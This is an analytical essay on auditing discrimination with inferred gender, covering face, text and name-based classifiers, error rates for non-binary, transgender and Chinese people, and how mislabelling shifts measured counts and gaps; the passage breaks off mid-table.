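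Two other companies from the survey also kept selling gender labels. Face++'s *Face Attributes* still advertised gender in December 2025. Clarifai's *Appearance Gender Classifier*, last updated in December 2023 and still listed in March 2025, sorts faces into "female and male appearance". But Clarifai describes the model's purpose as predicting people's gender, which largely undoes the distinction between appearance and gender.

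Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that vendors keep the classifier but let people correct its output, as a person can correct a stranger who calls them "sir". This could work in an app whose user is present, but it does little for an audit of pictures from the web, where the people do not know that anyone has labelled them. If an auditor can reach people to have labels corrected, it would be simpler to ask them their gender.

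### Evidence since 2019

The recall figures describe software from 2019. IBM and Microsoft have since withdrawn those classifiers, and Amazon may have improved its own, as vendors improved theirs on darker-skinned women after *Gender Shades*. Recall for non-binary people remains zero for any classifier that outputs only two categories. Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, reviewed the public documentation of Amazon's, Face++'s and Google's services against a list of 19 recommended practices, and found that Amazon and Face++ still used two categories. They did not test the software on photographs, so their review gives no newer error rates for trans women and men.

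Ferreira and Valença searched two large research databases for studies of how commercial face classification services treat LGBTI+ people, and found little. They note that such tests are hard to do because there are few suitable collections of photographs of trans and non-binary people, and using people's pictures this way raises ethical concerns. Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed their image files after the analysis and did not publish the collection, to protect the people in it. That was reasonable, but it means other researchers cannot test newer software on the same photographs. Raji and Buolamwini were able to do this with the photographs of parliamentarians.

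An auditor can offer a vision-language model a third answer besides "woman" and "man", but Elobaid's test does not show how such models would use it, because its images were divided into only those two groups.

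## Classifiers with more than two gender categories

Adding a third label to a two-label gender classifier is an obvious fix, but the classifier may rarely use it. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to label the people in pictures from five image generators, and tested including "nonbinary" as a possible answer. The model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 people, about one in 17,000.

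The people were generated and the prompts specified no gender, so there is no correct number to compare this with. But an auditor who asked the model the same question about real photographs would probably find almost no non-binary people. For their main study, Girrbach and colleagues offered only "female", "male" and "unclear". The "unclear" label mostly went to people who were hidden, small or blurred, so it did not work as a third gender either.

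The alternative is to train a classifier on examples of non-binary people, which few researchers have tried. Beretta's *Gender in Pixels* reviewed 65 computer-vision papers that acknowledge gender diversity and found six that went beyond two-category classification. Four of those six were about transgender people's faces, for example how hormone therapy affects recognition. Among papers that left non-binary people out, the most common reason was that the models or datasets under study had no category for them.

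### Faces from a Wikipedia list

In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) collected 2,000 photographs of 67 people from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities. They also collected 12,000 photographs of 168 women and men, balanced by race.

A two-label classifier trained on older Flickr pictures correctly labelled 51.67% of the new test pictures, and the best three-label classifier correctly labelled 90.39%. Most of that gain comes from the make-up of the test, because 510 of the 1,260 pictures showed non-binary people, for whom the two-label classifier had no correct label. On the other 750 pictures, the two-label classifier was right 87% of the time and the three-label classifier 89%. The three-label classifier's 92% accuracy on the non-binary pictures is more informative than the overall gain.

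The classifier may have scored well by memorising faces. Wu and colleagues had about 30 pictures of each non-binary person, and they report how many pictures, not how many people, they used for training and testing. If they split the pictures at random, nearly everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, and a network that had memorised 67 faces would score well without learning anything about gender. Their individual networks also did about 10 points better on training pictures than on new ones, which is a sign of memorisation.

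*GINN*, a study by Berta, Vacchetti and Cerquitelli at the Politecnico di Torino, used the same 2,000 photographs but trained on 55 people and tested on 12 others. The best of its four networks reached 94.4% accuracy.

That removed one shortcut but left another. The pictures of women and men came from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, so every non-binary face came from one collection and every other face from a different one. Collections differ in cropping, resolution and compression, and a network can learn to tell them apart. The scores suggest that this network may have done so. It did best on the non-binary class, which would be odd if it were judging only by the face, because that class merges nine identities. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for non-binary people, 0.93 for women and 0.92 for men.

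The test was also small. Even if the network had classified all 12 non-binary people correctly, its true recall for people like them could be as low as about 74%.

Make-up is another possible shortcut. Berta and colleagues checked which parts of each picture influenced the label and found that the eyes and lips stood out for non-binary people, perhaps because of make-up. Wu and colleagues print three sample faces, those of Adore Delano, Aja and Courtney Act, who are all best known as drag performers. A network trained on many such pictures might label a woman in heavy stage make-up non-binary and miss a non-binary person who wears none. Berta and colleagues are sceptical about using their classifier in the real world because the data cover so few non-binary people.

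Sometimes a third gender category is listed but not used. The template that Bahiru and Sinshaw used to audit face datasets lists three genders: male, female and "Other". Their dataset, BalancedFace, has nobody in "Other", which they attribute to "data limitations", and the classifiers they trained have only two gender labels. They describe the dataset as balanced across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. With two genders the number would be even, so they presumably counted three, in which case 63 of the combinations are empty.

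### Comments from gendered forums

Far more data is available for text. For *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023) collected 660,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit and 2.05 million posts from the blogging site Tumblr. They first tested uClassify, Readable and HackerFactor, three existing tools that guess an author's gender. On text by women and men, the tools were right between 42% and 57% of the time, although two of them were advertised as 70% accurate.

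The tools labelled much of the text by non-binary authors female, and uClassify did so for more than 91% of it. Jaiswal and colleagues read this as a stereotype of non-binary people as effeminate. A simpler explanation for uClassify's result is that it labels nearly everyone's writing female, including 95% of women's Reddit comments and 87% of men's.

Readable has a third label, "neutral", which it gave to 18% of non-binary authors' Reddit comments and 16.5% of their Tumblr posts. The precision and recall that Jaiswal and colleagues report imply that it gave the same label to about 15% of women's and 16% of men's Reddit comments, and to about 17% of each group's Tumblr posts. The label is therefore almost no evidence that an author is non-binary, although Jaiswal and colleagues call Readable the fairest of the three tools because of it.

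Jaiswal and colleagues then trained their own classifier with the labels "male", "female" and "non-binary". They started from BERT, a general language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. The table shows the percentage of texts the classifier labelled correctly.

| Training data | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Tumblr |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 84.4 | 37 |
| Tumblr only | 38 | 67.1 |
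| Half from each | 79 | 67 |

The classifier trained on Reddit recognised 93% of the Reddit comments by non-binary authors. When Jaiswal and colleagues tested each single-site classifier on the other site, it did barely better than the 36% a program would score by giving every text the same label.

The source of the labels largely explains this. Commenters had stated their own gender for just over 20% of the Reddit data. The researchers labelled the rest according to the subject forum where it was posted, using three forums for men, two for women and seven for non-binary people. They assumed that only members of each group comment there, so a parent asking for advice about a non-binary teenager would count as non-binary. A classifier can also do well on this test by recognising a forum's subject. One comment that the paper prints as a success discusses which pronouns people may use and whether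 they can still call themselves genderqueer, so its topic is enough to suggest the label. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a classifier would label a non-binary person's comment on an unrelated subject, such as bicycle repair.

The paper's test of ChatGPT supports this reading, because ChatGPT had not been trained on the forum labels. Given text by non-binary people, it identified the writer as non-binary in 88% of 500 comments on Reddit but only 48% of 500 posts on Tumblr, where people write about whatever they like.

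The Tumblr labels are better because they come from the gender or pronouns bloggers gave in their profiles. But the posts came from only 2,588 blogs, 230 of them by men, and each blog supplied hundreds of posts or more. Jaiswal and colleagues describe splitting the posts, rather than the bloggers, between training and testing, so the classifier could have learned to recognise individual writers, as the face classifier could have learned individual faces. The Tumblr classifier did best on men, who had the fewest blogs and the most posts per blog.

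Jaiswal and colleagues partly remedied this by giving the Tumblr classifier 5,000 labelled Reddit comments from each group. Its accuracy on Reddit rose to 77%, and it recognised 90% of non-binary authors' comments. They consider this the most realistic way to use such a classifier. But an auditor would first have to find 15,000 comments by people whose gender is known, and might then do better to audit those comments directly.

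### When one person in a hundred is non-binary

Non-binary people accounted for 40% of Wu and colleagues' test pictures, a third of the Turin dataset and 27% of the comments in the Reddit data. They would be much rarer in most collections that auditors examine, so a classifier with the same error rates would be wrong more often when it labels someone non-binary.

Suppose that 1% of people are non-binary. A three-label classifier has a recall of 70% for them and mislabels 5% of everyone else as non-binary. In a population of 10,000, it gives these results:

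| | People | Labelled "non-binary" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 100 | 70 |
| Women and men | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 565 |

The audit would report that 5.65% of people are non-binary, more than five times the correct share. Only 70 of the 565 people labeled non-binary, or 12%, would be labeled correctly, so any average for this group would mostly describe women and men. For at least half of these labels to be right, the classifier could mislabel at most 0.7% of women and men as non-binary.

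The published classifiers are not obviously better than this invented one. Wu and colleagues' best classifier was wrong about 80 of the 750 pictures of women and men. If half of those mistakes were "non-binary" labels, its precision for that label was 92% on the test set. In a population that is 1% non-binary, the same error rates would give a precision of 15%.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the total. The reported share is the correct share times 70%, plus the share of everyone else times 5%. Solving for the correct share gives (5.65 − 5) / (70 − 5) = 0.01, or 1%. But the answer depends heavily on the 5% error rate. If the auditor had measured that rate as 4.5%, the corrected share would be 1.8%, and at 5.5% it would be 0.2%. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 women and men whose gender the auditor already knows. The correction also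 fixes only the total, and doesn't show which 70 of the 565 people reported as non-binary are non-binary.

### How validation grows with the number of labels

A classifier with two labels can make two kinds of error. It can label a woman as a man or a man as a woman. With *k* labels, a member of any group can receive any of *k* − 1 wrong labels, so there are *k*(*k* − 1) kinds of error. That makes six kinds for three labels and 42 for seven, the number of race groups in the FairFace dataset.

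An auditor has to estimate each rate from self-identified members of the group, which requires very large samples for the smallest groups. If 1% of people are non-binary, finding 100 of them takes a random sample of about 10,000, and with only 100 people, a measured recall of 70% could be off by 9 points either way. If one non-binary person in thirty is agender, finding 100 agender people takes a sample of 300,000.

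The tests of commercial classifiers showed that error rates also depend on skin type and image quality, so six rates measured on one kind of picture may not hold for another. Measuring them separately for lighter- and darker-skinned people means measuring twelve rates.

Recruiting non-binary volunteers directly is much cheaper than drawing a random sample. But volunteers may differ from other non-binary people in how they look or write, and the celebrities on Wikipedia's list almost certainly do.

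*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a huge collection of web images, had a similar problem. It used the labels "male", "female", "mixed" and "unclear", none of which covers non-binary people. To gather enough examples of "mixed", the researchers had to accept weaker agreement between their labelling models than they required for the other three labels.

### Identity, appearance and uncertainty

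More data cannot help when a person's identity does not show. A non-binary person and a cisgender woman may have the same haircut, clothes and features. A face classifier will then give both the same label, and at least one label will be wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some non-binary people treat their identity as private, and that some look more feminine or more masculine depending on the company they are in. Dong and Wang hold that no tool can predict gender identity. A classifier may still find patterns that are more common among non-binary people, but because the group is small, most of the people who fit those patterns will not be non-binary, as in the example with 565 labels.

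A single third label also groups very different people together. Wu and colleagues' class combined people who described themselves as non-binary (24), genderfluid (16), genderqueer (11), agender (4) or in five other ways. *I'm fully who I am* (2023), a study of bias in language models, found a much wider range, with dozens of terms in self-descriptions from the community-run Nonbinary Wiki. About a third of the people used "nonbinary" and a fifth "genderqueer". Others used terms from particular cultures, such as the Samoan "fa'afafine" and the South Asian "hijra".

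If a platform treated genderfluid users well and agender users badly, an audit that merged them into one class would report a result between the two. Splitting the class would help only if the classifier could tell the groups apart, and these studies give no evidence that it could. Some people also belong in two categories. The wiki's entries include a "nonbinary man", a "nonbinary woman" and an "agender woman", and a classifier that must choose one label will get part of each description wrong.

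Wu et al. and Berta et al. both propose replacing gender categories with a scale from masculine to feminine. A film study shows how the middle of such a scale can be misleading. In *Exploring Computer Vision for Film Analysis*, Schmidt, El-Keilany et al. (2021) took one frame per second from five well-known films and used a classifier to score each face from 0 (male) to 1 (female). They averaged the scores in each frame and called the frame "androgynous" if the average fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

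A frame that shows a man with a score of 0.05 and a woman with a score of 0.95 has an average score of 0.5, so it counts as androgynous although neither face does. A single blurred face with a score of 0.5 gets the same label. Schmidt and colleagues themselves describe the class as "either multiple genders on one screen or uncertainty by the model". Dong and Wang call the label confusing and object that the study never discusses gender nonconformity.

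The classifier rated *The Wizard of Oz* the most androgynous film, applying that label in 41% of the frames that contained a face. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the film's human-like fantasy creatures, which the classifier could not identify as male or female. *Some Like It Hot*, in which two male musicians spend much of the film disguised as women, scored 28%, not far above *Metropolis* at 22%. On Schmidt and colleagues' explanation, the score for *The Wizard of Oz* reflects costumes such as the Cowardly Lion's more than it reflects gender.

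Averaging the scores of all the faces in a frame can also hide people. If two men each score 0.1 and a woman scores 0.9, the average is 0.37 and the frame counts as male. Scoring each face separately would solve that problem, but a middling score could still come from an androgynous face, poor lighting or a non-human face, such as a lion's.

### A label for visible nonconformity

A third label is easier to defend when it describes how people look and makes no claim about their identity, because some discrimination targets appearance. Dong and Wang point out that people seen as breaking gender norms, including cisgender people, can suffer harms that transgender and non-binary people who look conforming escape. If a shop's guards keep stopping women with short hair and men's clothes on their way to the women's toilets, an audit with two labels would average these women's treatment with that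 of all other women, or count some of them as men. Adding a label for visible nonconformity could help the audit find the problem.

Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano, who separates "traditional sexism", directed at women and femininity, from "oppositional sexism", directed at people who deviate from gender norms. They accept that software that recognises visible signs of nonconformity could measure some oppositional sexism. The concession is narrow, since elsewhere in the paper they call inferred gender unsuitable for measuring it. It is still the best argument for a wider set of labels, because an audit of oppositional sexism is meant to include the cisgender woman with short hair, so flagging her is not an error.

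None of the classifiers in this section was built for that purpose. The face classifiers learned from people's identities, and the text classifier learned from forums and profiles. A suitable classifier would learn from the judgements of people like those whose behaviour is under audit, such as guards or recruiters. These judges would have to answer two questions about each picture: whether they can see the person clearly, and whether the person looks like a man, a woman or neither. Recording the answers separately would keep blurred faces out of the "neither" group, where they ended up in the film study. The auditor would also need to know how often the judges disagree. If few people look nonconforming, false "neither" labels could still outnumber correct ones.

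The same classifier could do harm if someone else used it. Beretta warns that a security system designed to look for deviations from gender norms could treat the people it labels "Others" as a threat, and asks whether adding non-binary categories to computer vision might expose people to more surveillance. Security staff could use a working detector of gender nonconformity that an auditor built to check on them.

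## Guessing gender from names: a survey of 19,924 scholars

Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex, three large databases of scientific papers, have no verified record of authors' gender. Researchers who study the treatment of women in science therefore usually infer it from first names. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez et al., 2026) lists other users of name-based tools, including the US and UK patent offices and software that tells employers how many women apply for their jobs.

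### How a name becomes a label

A name tool uses a table of first names built from reference data, which record people's names and genders. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies in the reference data are women, the tool gives every new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. Most users convert this probability into a single label, so they label every Leslie a woman and mislabel the other 23%. A tool that uses only the name cannot do better, because labelling any Leslie a man would be wrong more often.

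Adding up the probabilities, which would count 100 people named Leslie as 77 women, gives a better total only if the reference data resemble the people in the audit. The reference data almost always come from a different population, because auditors use these tools when they have no gender data for the people they are studying.

Suppose the reference data contain equal numbers of women and men, and an auditor applies the tool to a research field that is 80% men. In the reference data, 77% of Leslies are women, a ratio of 3.35 women to each man. The field has one woman for every four men, so if people called Leslie enter it as often as others of their gender, the ratio falls to 3.35 / 4 = 0.84, and only 46% of its Leslies are women. The tool still labels all of them women, so it is wrong about 54% of them. Adding up the tool's probabilities also overcounts women, because it still gives 77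 women per 100 Leslies.

The share of women can vary widely within a single profession. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Lockhart and colleagues point out that a tool based on the whole membership would probably undercount women in the first section and overcount them in the second.

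Reference data from another country can also mislead, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2023) combines 36 sources from more than 150 countries. In its data, assigning the same gender to everyone named Leslie would be wrong 42% of the time.

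More data would not help much. Van Buskirk and colleagues tested their tool on three sets of researchers, in which 76% to 88% of people had well-documented names that belong overwhelmingly to one gender. The tool labelled about 99% of these people correctly, but only about 70% of those whose names are common among both women and men. Four paid services did no better overall. Guessing a person's country from their full name and using only that country's data did not consistently improve the results. For names missing from all 36 sources, the paid service NamSor did about as well as labelling everyone male.

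### The survey

Lockhart and colleagues tested name tools against scholars' own reports of their gender. Most earlier tests relied on other people's guesses, as in the test of genderComputer on StackOverflow user names. The researchers collected 139,882 email addresses of people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and sent each a survey with up to two reminders. They got 19,924 responses, or 14%, and discarded 16 that were abusive or jokes.

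Respondents gave their current gender, with the options man, woman, non-binary and self-describe. They were asked separately whether they considered themselves transgender, so a respondent could be both transgender and non-binary. The researchers then ran the names respondents had published under through four tools: Genderize.io, a commercial service; M3-Inference; and two R packages, predictrace and gender. They also gave Genderize.io the country of each author's institution.

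All four tools showed the same general pattern. The R package gender had the lowest overall error rate, 4.4%, and Genderize.io, the most popular tool, was close behind at 4.6%. The paper gives most detail on Genderize.io.

| Respondents | Misgendered by Genderize.io |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Men | about 1.9% |
| Women | about 6.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
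| Non-binary people | 100% |

The paper reports that the tool misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. The table's separate rates for men and women follow from that ratio, the overall error rate and the size of each group.

These errors barely change the estimated share of women in the whole sample. Among scholars who were women or men, about 41.4% were women, and the tool would have put the figure at 39.8%. The errors distort the estimate much more for Chinese scholars. In a group with equal numbers of Chinese women and men, the tool would label 57% of the women and 13% of the men "female", so an auditor would report 35% women instead of 50%. Someone comparing countries could mistake this error for a shortage of women in Chinese science.

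Even 43% may understate the problem, because Lockhart and colleagues left out everyone the tool could not label. Their test of race labels included 1,157 Chinese respondents and their test of gender labels only 968, so at least 16% of Chinese respondents were missing from the gender test. The same comparison for White respondents gives 3%. Some of the missing respondents may have skipped the gender question, but most of the difference probably comes from names that Genderize.io could not label.

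Women made up 88% of the misgendered Vietnamese respondents and 76% of the Chinese, but only 46% of the Japanese, so an auditor cannot correct the count by adding the same percentage of women for every Asian country. A stricter cut-off does not solve the problem either, because large differences between groups remained when the researchers kept only labels with a confidence of at least 99%.

The overall rate of 4.6% applies to social scientists who answered a survey, and a field with more Chinese authors would have a higher rate. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to apply better to other fields. That seems reasonable because those rates depend mostly on the names, but only 14% of those surveyed responded, and they may differ from other authors.

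### Transgender and non-binary scholars

Face classifiers often fail trans women and trans men, but most of the name tools' 57% error rate for transgender respondents has a different cause. Of the transgender respondents whom Genderize.io misgendered, 92% were also non-binary, so no tool with only two gender labels could have classified them correctly.

The tool misgendered about 55 of the 97 transgender respondents in the chart of error rates, or 57%. About 51 of those 55 were non-binary. The other four or so were among the roughly 46 trans women and trans men, an error rate of about 9%. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%, but it is far below 57% and may be no higher than the rate for women in general. The paper reports an error rate of 8% for trans men, while the face classifiers in the Instagram test misgendered 29.5% of trans men on average.

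A likely reason for the difference is that people can choose their names. A trans man who publishes as "David" gives the tool the same evidence as any other David. Yet the error rate was even higher, at 69%, among transgender respondents who had changed their first name. Many of them were probably non-binary, and the tool would have mislabeled them whatever name they chose.

Only 36% of the non-binary respondents described themselves as transgender, so a test that recruited only transgender people would miss most of the non-binary people, whom the tool always misclassifies. The paper's text gives the number of non-binary respondents as 139, but its chart gives 150. On either count, they were less than 1% of the people tested and accounted for about a sixth of all the errors.

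These errors also raise the error rates of other groups that include non-binary people. Non-binary people made up 52% of the misgendered gay respondents and 60% of the misgendered respondents with disabilities. This overlap does not fully explain the higher error rate for people with disabilities, because even among cisgender people the tool misgendered those with disabilities 60% more often than others. Lockhart and colleagues offer no firm explanation for this.

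### What romanised Chinese names leave out

English-language databases list Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, usually using the Pinyin system without tone marks. This removes much of the information about gender. The given names 伟 and 薇 are masculine and feminine respectively, but both become "Wei". A reader who sees only "Zhang, Wei" in a list of authors cannot recover the original characters.

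Spanish names retain far more gender information in English databases than Chinese names do. In one set of researchers from Van Buskirk and colleagues' test data, 47% of those with apparently Chinese names had a given name that was either missing from the reference data or only weakly tied to one gender, compared with 5% of those with apparently English names.

Large language models are trained on text in many languages, so they might classify these names more accurately than a table does. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested this on 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin. The names came from a dataset of about 30 million shareholders of companies registered in China, which gives the share of women among people with each name. The researchers drew equal numbers of mostly female, somewhat female, somewhat male and mostly male names, so their sample contained many more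 ambiguous names than a random sample of Chinese people would.

They asked each model to answer "Male", "Female" or "Unknown", and counted a label as correct if it matched the gender of most people with that name. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures and does not appear in the paper itself. Half the names belong mostly to women, so the values in that column should be close to 50%.

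| Tool | Names labelled | Labels that were correct | Labels that were "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | about 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | about 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | about 69% |

The language models look much more accurate than Genderize.io when each tool is judged only on the names it labelled, but much of that lead comes from their labelling mostly easy names. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the names. On the 735 names that both it and Genderize.io labelled, each was correct 85.4% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still beat Genderize.io on the names they both labelled, 87.7% to 80.9%, but that lead is less than half the one in the table. A third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, behaved much like Haiku, labelling 7.6% of names and getting 81.7% of those right.

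The language models also distort a count of women by labeling some names and not others. Gemini answered "Unknown" much less often for feminine Chinese names than for masculine ones. An auditor who dropped the "Unknown" answers would report about 82% women in a list where half the names belong mostly to women. Genderize.io undercounted Chinese women in the survey of social scientists, so replacing it with Gemini could turn an undercount into an overcount.

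Coverage also depends on how the auditor words the request. In a trial on 200 names, Pipal and colleagues asked Haiku which gender a name was more commonly associated with. Haiku then labelled all 200 instead of 8% of them, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 55%, little better than chance. Genderize.io has a similar trade-off between coverage and accuracy. When the researchers specified that the names were Chinese, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.7% and its coverage fell from 79% to 50%.

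These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recognise more names, but they would still face the same limit as with Leslie. Even the best possible tool, which would always choose the majority gender for each name, would on average be right about only 79.7% of the people with one of these 10,000 names. The limit would be higher in a sample with fewer ambiguous names, but no model can tell the gender of a particular author called Wei from the name alone.

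With mostly Western names, the choice of tool hardly matters. Pipal and colleagues also tested the tools on 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose gender a research assistant had judged from public profiles. Every tool was right about at least 97% of the authors it labelled.

### What happens when a study drops unlabelled names

Studies of women in science commonly exclude authors whose gender their classifier cannot determine. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) uses the tool that Van Buskirk and colleagues built, and leaves authors labelled "unknown" out of analyses that compare women and men. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) excludes authors with the most common Chinese and Korean surnames, because Genderize.io does poorly on Chinese and Korean first names, and then drops anyone else whose gender remains undetermined.

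Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) handled the problem more carefully in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, setting a separate confidence cut-off for each country and period so that at least 90% of labels would be correct on test data. They also tried several ways of splitting Chinese, Japanese and Korean names, since a two-part given name can look like a first and a middle name. Even so, they could assign both a country and a gender to 1,257,016 of 2,430,109 authors, or 52%. Their main finding, that papers with a woman as first or last author receive fewer citations than expected, therefore describes authors whose names passed the cut-off.

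Exclusion affects some groups more than others. Wang and colleagues applied a popular open-source tool, gender-guesser, to the names of 4.5 million scientists. The tool assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but to only about 10% of Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian names. Results were similar for three other sources of gender labels.

Labeling a smaller share of names from one group than another can skew a count of women even when every label is correct. In a hypothetical field, 30% of the 1,000 scientists with English names are women, as are 45% of the 1,000 with Chinese names. The tool labels 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, with the same rate for women and men within each group.

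| | English names | Chinese names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scientists | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Women among them | 300 | 450 | 750 (37.5%) |
| Labelled scientists | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Women among them | 270 | 45 | 315 (31.5%) |

The auditor would report 31.5% women instead of 37.5%. A check of the labels would find no errors, because the missing women never received a label. If women were less common among the scientists with Chinese names, the auditor would overstate the share of women instead.

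Dropping unclear names can also directly remove a larger share of women than of men. In a set of 10,464 language-technology researchers, Van Buskirk and colleagues found that 85% of the men but only 78% of the women had common, strongly gendered names. Women made up 27.3% of the set. Counting everyone the tool could label gave an estimate of 26.8%. Counting only people with clear names made the labels more accurate but lowered the estimate to 25.5%.

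The same tools can influence whom researchers cite. Some papers now include a "citation diversity statement", in which the authors use software to estimate the gender balance of their reference list. Wang and colleagues compared 216 such papers with 432 similar papers from the same journals. Women's names made up 30.8% of the cited names in papers with a statement and 23.8% in the others. The share of men's names hardly differed. Most of the difference came from names whose gender the software could not determine. Their share was 8.6 percentage points lower in papers with a statement, and the share of Chinese names was 3.2 points lower.

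A journal that judged such statements by the share of recognisable women's names would conclude that they work, even though they may have reduced citations to women whose names were not recognised. Wang and colleagues conclude that women with unrecognised names were cited less, but their data do not show this, because they could not tell which of these authors were women. The comparison also does not establish that the statements caused the difference, since researchers who write them may differ in other ways from those who do not.

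Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with 750 people in the United States. Participants chose six scholars for a real Facebook advertisement from a list that gave first names and academic details but not gender. The researchers then told half of the participants what percentage of their choices were women, and asked everyone to pick a seventh scholar. This feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who picked a woman from China, South Korea or Thailand rose from 8.2% to 10.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

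Unfamiliarity with Asian names does not seem to explain this. In a second experiment, with 1,443 people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, the Chinese and South Korean participants reacted in much the same way. Feedback raised their choice of Western women from 7.8% to 17.7%, but their choice of Chinese and South Korean women only from 8.1% to 9.0%. The simplest explanation is that they could not tell from a romanised name who was a woman either. Stating each scholar's gender would have tested this directly, but the researchers did not run that version of the experiment.

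A study can keep people with unclear names if it has another source of information about them. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, labelled 5,670 computer scientists at US universities. They accepted the name tool's label only above a confidence of 75%, or 85% for East Asian names, and otherwise used the gender that student assistants perceived in photographs on public websites. The combined labels matched the self-reported gender of 794 (98%) of the 811 people who reported it. But students had to look up every person, which would be impractical for the 2.4 million authors in Nakajima and colleagues' data.

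## How wrong labels change a measured disparity

In the survey of scholars, Genderize.io misgendered women far more often than men, yet its estimate of the share of women was close to correct. An auditor therefore cannot judge from error rates alone how wrong a result is. That also depends on how many women and men there are and, when the audit compares their outcomes, on which women and men the tool misgenders.

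### Counting women

The people a tool labels "woman" are the women it recognises plus the men it mislabels. If the data contain only women and men, and everyone gets a label, then:

measured share of women = (recall for women × true share of women) + (error rate for men × true share of men)

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply to a company, and an auditor uses a tool with a recall of 80% for women and 95% for men. The tool labels 400 women and 25 men "woman", so the auditor reports that 42.5% of applicants are women instead of 50%.

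The same tool would overcount women in a field with few of them. If 10% of applicants were women, it would report 12.5%, because the mislabelled men would outnumber the mislabelled women. If 20% were women, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the reported share would be correct, even though the tool would still misgender one woman in five. A correct share is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are correct.

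An audit of representation often compares two collections, such as two newspapers. Subtracting the formula for one from the formula for the other gives:

measured difference = true difference × (recall for women + recall for men − 1)

With recalls of 80% and 95%, the factor is 0.75, so a 20-point difference between the newspapers would look like 15 points. This holds only if the tool has the same error rates on both collections. Face++ had very different error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women, so it could produce a 14-point gap where none existed.

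### Comparing how women and men fare

Audits of hiring, pay or citations compare outcomes, and here precision matters instead of recall. Everyone labelled "woman" goes into one average, including the men among them. If W and M are the true hiring rates of women and men, and errors are unrelated to who gets hired, the two measured rates are:

rate for people labelled "woman" = precision for women × W + (1 − precision for women) × M

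rate for people labelled "man" = precision for men × M + (1 − precision for men) × W

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

measured gap = (precision for women + precision for men − 1) × (M − W)

When a classifier labels some women as men and some men as women, the averages of the two labelled groups move closer together. If a company hired 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the measured gap would be smaller than the true gap of 10 percentage points.

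| | People | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled "woman" | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Men labelled "woman" | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| All labelled "woman" | 425 | 130 | 30.6% |
| Men labelled "man" | 475 | 190 | 40% |
| Women labelled "man" | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All labelled "man" | 575 | 220 | 38.3% |

Of the 425 people the classifier labels as women, 400 are women (94.1%), and of the 575 it labels as men, 475 are men (82.6%). These errors multiply the gap by 0.767 (0.941 + 0.826 − 1), shrinking it from 10 points to about 7.7.

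Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) derived the same result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* for software that has to treat two groups alike. They advise tightening the limit on the measured gap. To keep its true gap below 5 points, a company would have to keep the gap between these labelled groups below 3.8. If the two precisions add up to only 100%, the labels carry no information about gender, and the measured gap is zero whatever the true gap is.

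The factor depends on precision, which varies with the proportions of women and men, so an auditor cannot take it from a tool's published test results. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants were women, the same recalls would give a precision of 64% for women and 97.7% for men. The factor would fall to 0.62, and the auditor would report a 10-point gap as about 6 points. If 900 were women, the factor would be only 0.34, because most of the people labelled "man" would be women. So with this tool, the measured gap shrinks more in an unbalanced applicant pool than in a balanced one. A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. At a factor of 0.767, an audit needs about 1.7 times as many people to detect the gap as it would with correct labels.

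### Errors that depend on the outcome

The formula assumes that the company treated women the tool misread like other women, and men it misread like other men. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) uses the same formula and notes that it relies on independent errors. Real errors may not be independent. For example, recruiters may turn away women with short hair, whom a face classifier is more likely to label male. They may also reject applicants with Chinese names, and a name tool misgenders many Chinese women.

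Suppose the company hired 10% of the 100 misread women. Since the rate for all women is 30%, it must have hired 35% of the other 400. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

| Hiring rate of the 100 misread women | Hiring rate of the other 400 women | Rate for people labelled "woman" | Rate for people labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
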